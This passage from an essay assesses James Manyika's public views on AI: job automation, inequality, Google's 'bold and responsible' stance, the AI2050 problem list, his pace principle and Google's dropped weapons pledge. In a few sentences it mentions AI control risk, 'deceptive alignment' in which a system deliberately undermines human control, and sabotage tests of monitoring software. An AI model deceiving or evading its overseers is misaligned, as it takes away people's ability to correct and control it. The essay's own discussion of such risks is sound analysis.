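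This reply shows that missed use is a real concern, but not that it is large in any given case. Showing that requires evidence about a particular tool and a particular alternative, which is available for breast screening but not for many other products. A fair assessment of missed use should also count overuse, as the UN body did.

### Tasks and occupations

Manyika's case against mass job loss is based on the fact that an occupation is made up of many tasks. In 2021 he said that, over two decades, AI and related technologies could automate about half of the tasks people do at work, but nearly all of the tasks in at most 10% of occupations. By May 2026, he told Newton, many more tasks had become automatable, and the longest task that a machine could reliably finish had grown from about a minute in 2017 to more than four hours. But the share of occupations in which machines could do 90% of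 the tasks was still under 10%.

His explanation is that tasks depend on one another, so work can go only as fast as its slowest part. Suppose an insurance clerk spends half an hour reading each claim and half an hour discussing it with the customer. If AI does the reading in seconds, each claim still takes half an hour. The clerk becomes twice as productive, but the insurer still needs clerks to talk to customers.

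It may not need as many of them, however. If the number of claims stays the same, half the clerks can now handle them all. The arithmetic is the same for any job in which the automated part no longer takes up human time:

| Share of working time automated | Output per worker | Jobs left if demand stays the same | Growth in demand needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 67% | 50% |
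| Half | 2 times | 50% | 100% |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 10% | 900% |

An occupation can lose half its jobs without coming anywhere near full automation, so the figure of under 10% is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. Manyika needs a further argument that demand will grow.

Manyika gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, but banks opened so many new branches that the number of American tellers grew from the early 1970s until about 2006. He expects something similar in software, because the world wants far more of it than programmers have been able to write. He also cites research by the economist David Autor and others showing that over 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. But he accepts that demand for some kinds of work is limited, and he expects more job losses there.

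AGI is a harder problem for him. On the 2021 podcast, Perry suggested that increasingly general AI would eventually take over all tasks, including new ones. Manyika replied that AGI was a long way off, and said he did not know what would happen to work in a world with AGI in both mind and body. In an essay he has since co-written, he expects the remaining gaps between AI and human cognition to close soon. If they do, many of the slow steps in office work could disappear, and AI could do many of the new office jobs as well. His forecast for the next decade would then rest mainly on his view that businesses adopt technology slowly. He points out that San Francisco has had driverless cars for three years while people in Chicago have barely noticed them.

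### The bet

Newton put two forecasts to Manyika. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thinks that all white-collar work will be automatable within 18 months, and Amodei predicts very high unemployment. Manyika answered, "let's take the bet." He said that some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would vanish within two years, and "two years is up". He was also willing to bet that AI would not automate away 10% of jobs in the next year. He repeated the "two years is up" line in his October 2026 Bloomberg interview, Kanchwala reports.

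It is a good line, but it doesn't refute either man. Manyika did not say who had made the failed prediction, and that prediction differs from both forecasts Newton had described. Suleyman's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and employers may take years to use an ability that already exists. Manyika's own bet has no stake and no agreed way to count jobs automated by AI.

The labour-market evidence Manyika cites supports his view so far. "Not much has happened yet", he told Newton, either to productivity or to employment. One much-discussed paper, which he recalled as "Canaries in the Coal Mine", found sharp falls in entry-level hiring. Manyika objected that the falls began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and well before most companies adopted such tools, so he attributed most of the decline to monetary conditions and the aftermath of Covid-19. The timing is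 good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but AI may have deepened it since. He also said that demand for software developers was rising, while Newton noted that some chief executives were cutting 5% of their staff to prepare for AI.

The UN body's report cites research by the International Labour Organization suggesting that AI will help workers more than it displaces them in the foreseeable future. That research dates from 2023, when AI could do much less. Most experts in the UN poll were concerned about harm to workers.

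### Transitions and access

Manyika told Newton that he lies awake over how workers will get from one job to the next. He pointed to the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese competition. It affected about four million jobs, a small number for an economy of that size, but for the people in those places and occupations "it was everything". He said governments did not provide nearly enough support, such as safety nets and wage insurance. In 2021 he had also complained that companies can write off spending on machines against tax but get no comparable help for training people.

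Manyika also worries about wages. Many of the jobs that are hard to automate, such as care work, pay badly. AI assistance can also raise one worker's pay and lower another's. A radiologist whose software reads the scans may have more time for skilled work and earn more. Another worker may be paid less because AI has taken over the difficult part of the job and almost anyone could do the rest. Both would still count as employed, so Manyika could win his bet even if many people became poorer.

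His other great concern is access. He told Newton there is "no law of economics or nature that says everybody will benefit", and at Chatham House he recalled that Covid-19 vaccines had reached some countries and not others. He has warned for years that the digital divide could become an "AI divide". Semafor's *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024) reports that he gave this warning in New York, and Gibson's *Google unveils new African investments* (2026) reports that he repeated it in Johannesburg. His remedies include training, support for more languages, and cheaper or freely downloadable models such as Google's Gemma.

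These would help people use AI but do less about who owns it. A farmer in Zambia could have excellent free tools while nearly all the profits went to California. In 2021, before he joined Google, Manyika warned that the scale of the technology could leave a few companies and countries with most of the benefits. Google is now one of those companies. In the UN poll, 74% of the experts were concerned about inequality arising from control and ownership of AI.

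### When a warning does harm

Manyika thinks frightening forecasts about jobs are both wrong and harmful. He told Newton that the AI field is "scaring everybody" with talk of wiping out half of all jobs, and that this may keep people from benefiting from the technology. That is plausible, since the UN body's definition of missed use includes distrust as a cause. For example, a patient who has heard that AI is a menace may refuse a scan that uses it.

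Manyika's complaint about job forecasts is that they cause "unfounded" fear. He cannot say that about fear of extinction while holding that any existential risk must be taken seriously. His complaint therefore does not conflict with his signing the CAIS statement, even though a warning about extinction is surely more frightening than one about jobs.

Unlike the CAIS statement, the job forecast Manyika attacks gives a number and a date, so anyone can check it when the date arrives. The CAIS statement only calls for reducing a risk. Manyika would probably accept a similar call about unemployment, since he wants governments to support displaced workers better than they did after the China shock. His complaint about the job forecast would also apply to an executive who announced, without good evidence, that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

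Mass unemployment would be terrible, but a society could notice it and respond, whereas nobody would be left to respond to extinction. This is a good reason to speak up about extinction at lower odds than one would require for job losses.

However, a true warning can frighten people away from useful tools just as a false one can. Whether the warning is still worth giving depends on how likely the danger is and whether the warning makes anyone safer. If the chance of extinction is 1%, even a slight reduction in the risk matters more than some lost enthusiasm for AI. If it is one in a million, the figure Manyika used as an illustration, the case for alarming the public is much weaker, and quietly funding safety research might be better. His complaint about job forecasts is therefore a reason for him to say roughly how likely he thinks extinction is, which he has not done.

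## Opportunity, regulation and the pace of development

Google uses the phrase "bold and responsible" to describe promoting AI while warning about it. Manyika (2023) explained the phrase in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, published on 10 May 2023, twenty days before the CAIS statement. He said it meant getting the most benefit for society while dealing with the problems AI brings. He conceded a "natural tension" between the two aims but wrote that Google should embrace it, because a company can stay bold in the long run only if it is responsible from the start.

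That is often true of ordinary products. A carmaker that skips its brake tests will eventually face lawsuits and lose customers. But the argument works only if the careless company pays for the harm it does, and Manyika pointed out in 2021 that polluters paid almost nothing for their carbon emissions. A careless AI company might likewise win the market and leave other people with the damage.

In *Reskilling the World for AI feat. Google's James Manyika*, an episode of Salesforce's podcast Ask More of AI, he said that the phrase might sound like a contradiction but wasn't one. He was right, since a driver can want to arrive both quickly and safely. But embracing the tension doesn't help the driver choose a speed on an icy road.

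Manyika came closest to specifying a pace in Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), when the interviewer asked whether competition with Microsoft and OpenAI was good for responsibility. He replied that half the world thought Google was too slow and the other half thought it was too fast. He said Google was going at a pace that "feels about right to us" and would correct its course as it learned. Complaints from both sides don't show that the pace was right, because one side may have been correct. Correcting course along the way is trial and error, which was reasonable for releasing the chatbots of 2023 but would not be for releasing a system that nobody could stop. Manyika had said in 2021 that trial and error might not work for AGI.

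Manyika tends to describe the possibilities to doomers and the risks to optimists because he wants to keep both in view. "We should be comfortable enough to hold both things in mind," he told Platformer. Because his emphasis depends on his audience, any single quotation from him is a poor guide to his overall view.

### Ten problems to solve by 2050

Manyika's most systematic attempt to address opportunity and danger together is AI2050, a research programme at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences that he chairs with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It starts from a thought experiment about what people would have had to solve for AI to have turned out very good for society by 2050. Manyika later wrote an essay on this question, "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", for the collection *The Digitalist Papers*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes,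 he writes that the world has "for good reason" been struggling with how to get AI right.

Manyika's answer for the programme is the *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, which has ten problems in four groups. He last updated it in June 2023, within weeks of signing the CAIS statement.

| No. | Group | What people had to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities | The scientific and technical limits on more powerful AI, including AGI |
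| 2 | Capabilities | Faults that cause harm or lose public trust, such as bias, inaccuracy and poor security |
| 3 | Capabilities | Safety, control and alignment of increasingly powerful AI and eventually AGI |
| 4 | Impact | Using AI on one or more of humanity's greatest challenges, such as health or climate |
| 5 | Impact | The economic effects of AI, including the future of work |
| 6 | Impact | Access to AI and a share in developing it, especially for those now left out |
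| 7 | Responsibility | Responsible research and deployment in different settings and cultures |
| 8 | Responsibility | Misuse, and competition and coordination between countries and companies |
| 9 | Co-evolution | Adapting governments, institutions and education to AI |
| 10 | Co-evolution | What it means to be human, and how to live well if work no longer fills our time |

The two main ways that AI might cause extinction fall under different problems on Manyika's list. Control risk falls under the third, whose examples include systems that rewrite themselves, goals that drift, and "catastrophic risks". Misuse falls mainly under the eighth, along with autonomous weapons, treaties that countries can verify, and races to develop AI at the expense of safety. The list does not mention extinction, but anyone who worked seriously on these two problems would be doing what the CAIS statement asks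 for.

The problems are not numbered by priority, though a ranking would be useful because the first and third conflict. Each advance in capability makes systems harder to control. Because the thought experiment assumes success, it cannot show which problem should wait or how likely success is. If all ten solutions were necessary and each had an independent 90% chance of being achieved, the chance of achieving all ten would be only about 35%.

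The ten failures are also not equally bad. A society that failed to spread access to AI could try again the following decade, but by Manyika's reasoning, a loss of control may be irreversible. The third problem should therefore take priority over the first whenever the two conflict.

Manyika defines "solve" as making enough progress on a problem to "stay significantly ahead" of it while AI keeps advancing. He was therefore already thinking about safety in terms of relative speed three years before he gave Bloomberg his principle about pace.

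### What he wants from governments

In October 2026 Manyika said that AI was too important not to regulate, and that industry, government and society should share responsibility for overseeing it. Kanchwala's report of the Bloomberg interview also draws on other conversations. Its quotation about jobs matches word for word what Manyika told Newton in May, so he may not have repeated it to Bloomberg. Kanchwala attributes the remarks on existential risk to Bloomberg, and they do not appear in the published Platformer interview.

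Manyika wants governments to help people benefit from AI as well as prevent harm. In a *Foreign Affairs* article with the economist Michael Spence, he argued that AI probably won't raise productivity across the economy, or support inclusive growth, "if its use is left to market forces". Downes, in *The Coming AI Revolution*, identifies that sentence as the key to the article. The claim is notable from a Google executive, since Google has benefited greatly from market forces. On its public policy site, Google defines AI responsibility as both reducing risks and improving people's lives.

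When Newton asked for one or two policies that would spread the gains, Manyika suggested training, AI literacy, and making it easier to invest in schools, science and infrastructure. All of these could help, but none would limit what a company may build. That is a reasonable answer to Newton's question, but it doesn't address what a regulator should be able to forbid, which matters much more for extinction risk.

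He has also worked on governance at the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with Manyika and Carme Artigas of Spain as its co-chairs. Manyika told Platformer that it had dealt with some 190 countries, and that the vast majority agreed on the basics:

- AI should rest on human rights and respect for international law.
- People should consider both its possibilities and its harms.
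- Everyone should be able to take part in developing and using it.

Three years later, Manyika said, "We haven't made much progress." He said countries had agreed on the principles, but putting them into practice was taking much longer.

This is not surprising, because a government can accept all three principles without giving anything up. The body's final report was more concrete. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a fund to help poorer countries, but not an international agency with enforcement powers. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. Neither can stop a company from training or releasing a model, so Manyika's verdict seems fair, at least on catastrophic risk.

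### What the pace principle would require

Manyika came closest to a rule for the pace of AI development in October 2026, when he gave this principle: "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." This is slightly weaker than his AI2050 definition, which asks people to stay well ahead of the problems, because it only requires them to keep up.

Applying the principle would require measuring both what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks. The first is easier because researchers already have many benchmarks, while there is no agreed scale for the second. Testers can try to break a model's safeguards, or instruct a model to sabotage its work and see whether monitoring software detects it. But passing such tests is good evidence only about the current model.

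The company or its regulator would then need to decide, before seeing the results, what counts as falling behind and what happens next. Because the principle compares two speeds, a company could comply either by slowing development or by putting more people and computing power into safety. It would have to slow down only if safety research could not speed up enough.

Google has part of such a system in its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for finding and limiting dangers in its most powerful models. In February 2025 Manyika and Hassabis used Google's *Responsible AI* to announce an update to the framework. The update covered stronger security against model theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. They wrote that Google had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0.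 They also described AGI as "coming into sharper focus", two months after Manyika had told Chatham House that the field was nowhere near control risks.

The framework covers only Google, though, and Google judges its own results. Whether that is enough depends on what Manyika means by "our ability". If he means AI companies' ability to control their own models, a good internal framework might satisfy the principle. If he means society's ability, then by his own account several parts of it are lagging. He has said that little progress followed the UN's work and that the field may be failing to give people confidence in a plan for displaced workers. He also uses the word "complexities" to describe AI's effects on society. On this broader reading, AI's capability has arguably already outrun our ability to manage it, and the principle would call for either slower development or much more effort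 from governments.

### The calls to slow down

Others in the industry did call for a slower pace in 2026. Hassabis was cautious at first. When an interviewer at the AI summit in Delhi in February asked whether he could slow down to give specialists more time, he said his company could contribute but was only one participant (Malay Mail, 2026). The usual difficulty is that a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making anyone safer.

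By July, Demis Hassabis had proposed that the United States set up a standards body for AI. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that companies would give the body new models 30 days before launch, and that the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if it found serious risks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that most of the body's board would be independent, and that the rules would apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei published similar proposals at around the same time.

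The plan supplies much of what Manyika's principle lacks, including an outside judge and a response if the tests go badly. But a check before launch comes late for control risk, because a company may use a model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, before offering the model to customers.

Amodei went further on 12 September, asking the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026)). A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers, and Altman's support for a voluntary slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the details of Amodei's idea needed work but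 the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Manyika's post for Google, *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (2026), appeared three days after Amodei's appeal. Its theme is that the true measure of AI is who it helps. The timing is only weak evidence that the post was a reply, since companies often plan such posts well in advance.

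Manyika's principle that capability should not outrun our ability to manage risk is better evidence of his position, and it puts him closer to Amodei than his tone suggests. Amodei's appeal makes sense only if safety measures have already fallen behind. Anyone who believes they have, and who accepts Manyika's principle, should want either a slowdown or a rapid improvement in safety. So if Manyika disagrees with Amodei, he must think that safety is keeping up, that it can catch up without a slowdown, or that a slowdown would not work, but he does not appear to have said which.

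He also does not appear to have endorsed Amodei's appeal or Hassabis's plan, or to have signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. That statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The absence of Manyika's signature doesn't show that he opposed the statement. He may have objected to the ban, thought the conditions too vague, or preferred not to commit his employer. But his signature on the CAIS statement doesn't show that he supported this one either, because the CAIS statement called for making AI extinction risk a global priority, whereas the ban would have stopped part of the work that Google DeepMind exists to do.

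### The charge of having it both ways

Critics complained about Manyika's two-sidedness well before this. In a 2023 profile of Manyika, De Vynck described a "duality" in how he insisted that Google was the right steward for a bright future with AI, then signed a warning about extinction. Futurism's *Bad things could happen*, which took its title from his concession to De Vynck, was harsher. It called his position "convenient and ultimately meaningless" and compared him to Altman, whom it described as Silicon Valley's "king of cognitive dissonance".

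Futurism is right about the words it quotes. "Bad things could happen" is true of almost any technology, and no future event could show that Manyika was wrong to say it. The charge of dissonance is weaker, because a surgeon can recommend an operation and warn that it might kill the patient, and we would think less of one who left out either part. The surgeon's advice is useful because it includes a rough idea of the odds and of when to stop operating. Manyika has never given odds of extinction. His pace principle begins to address when to stop, but he has yet to say what would count as breaking it.

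His employer's interests may also bias Manyika's views. Newton asked him how he could tell whether he was hearing the labour economist in his head or the Google executive. Manyika said the voice alongside the economist's was more the AI researcher's than the executive's. He may be sincere, but people are seldom aware of their own biases, so introspection is a poor test. His willingness to say things that are awkward for Google is more reassuring. He has expressed doubts about market forces and admitted that AI had not yet produced the economy-wide productivity gains he hoped for. A better test would be a case where he chose the responsible course even though it cost Google a lot of money.

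### The pledge on weapons

The critics' best evidence is a change Google made to its own rules. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

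On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 *AI Principles*. The new version has three headings, "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together", and no list of excluded applications. It commits Google to developing AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and to human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Both ideas were in the 2018 version. Without the list, Google can now take on a weapons project it would once have had to reject, if it judges that the benefits are large enough.

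Manyika and Hassabis announced the change, as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports. Their post gave several reasons:

1. AI had evolved rapidly since 2018, from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use.
2. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published frameworks that companies could follow.
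3. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead. Companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security".

The first reason does not justify dropping the pledge. A general-purpose model can help an army write reports or plan deliveries, but the 2018 pledge covered only technology whose *principal* purpose was to injure people, so Google could have kept it no matter how many uses its other products had. The second reason justifies dropping the pledge only if the outside frameworks contain an equivalent ban, and the post does not claim that they do.

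The third argument is serious. If authoritarian states are building AI weapons, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help may be unable to defend itself. Someone could accept this and still care a great deal about extinction. But Manyika and Hassabis did not make the argument openly. In their post, they never mention weapons or surveillance, or say that Google had dropped its promises about them. Bicheno (2025) remarks in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* that Google didn't highlight the change but that plenty of journalists noticed it anyway.

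Google's "concrete standards" lasted less than seven years, and the company gave international competition as one of its reasons for rewriting them. This does not contradict the CAIS statement, which does not mention weapons, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on a company's safety promises. Competition is also the pressure most likely to lead a laboratory to develop capabilities faster than it can make them safe. A voluntary version of Manyika's pace principle could be dropped as the weapons pledge was, which is a good reason to put it in law.
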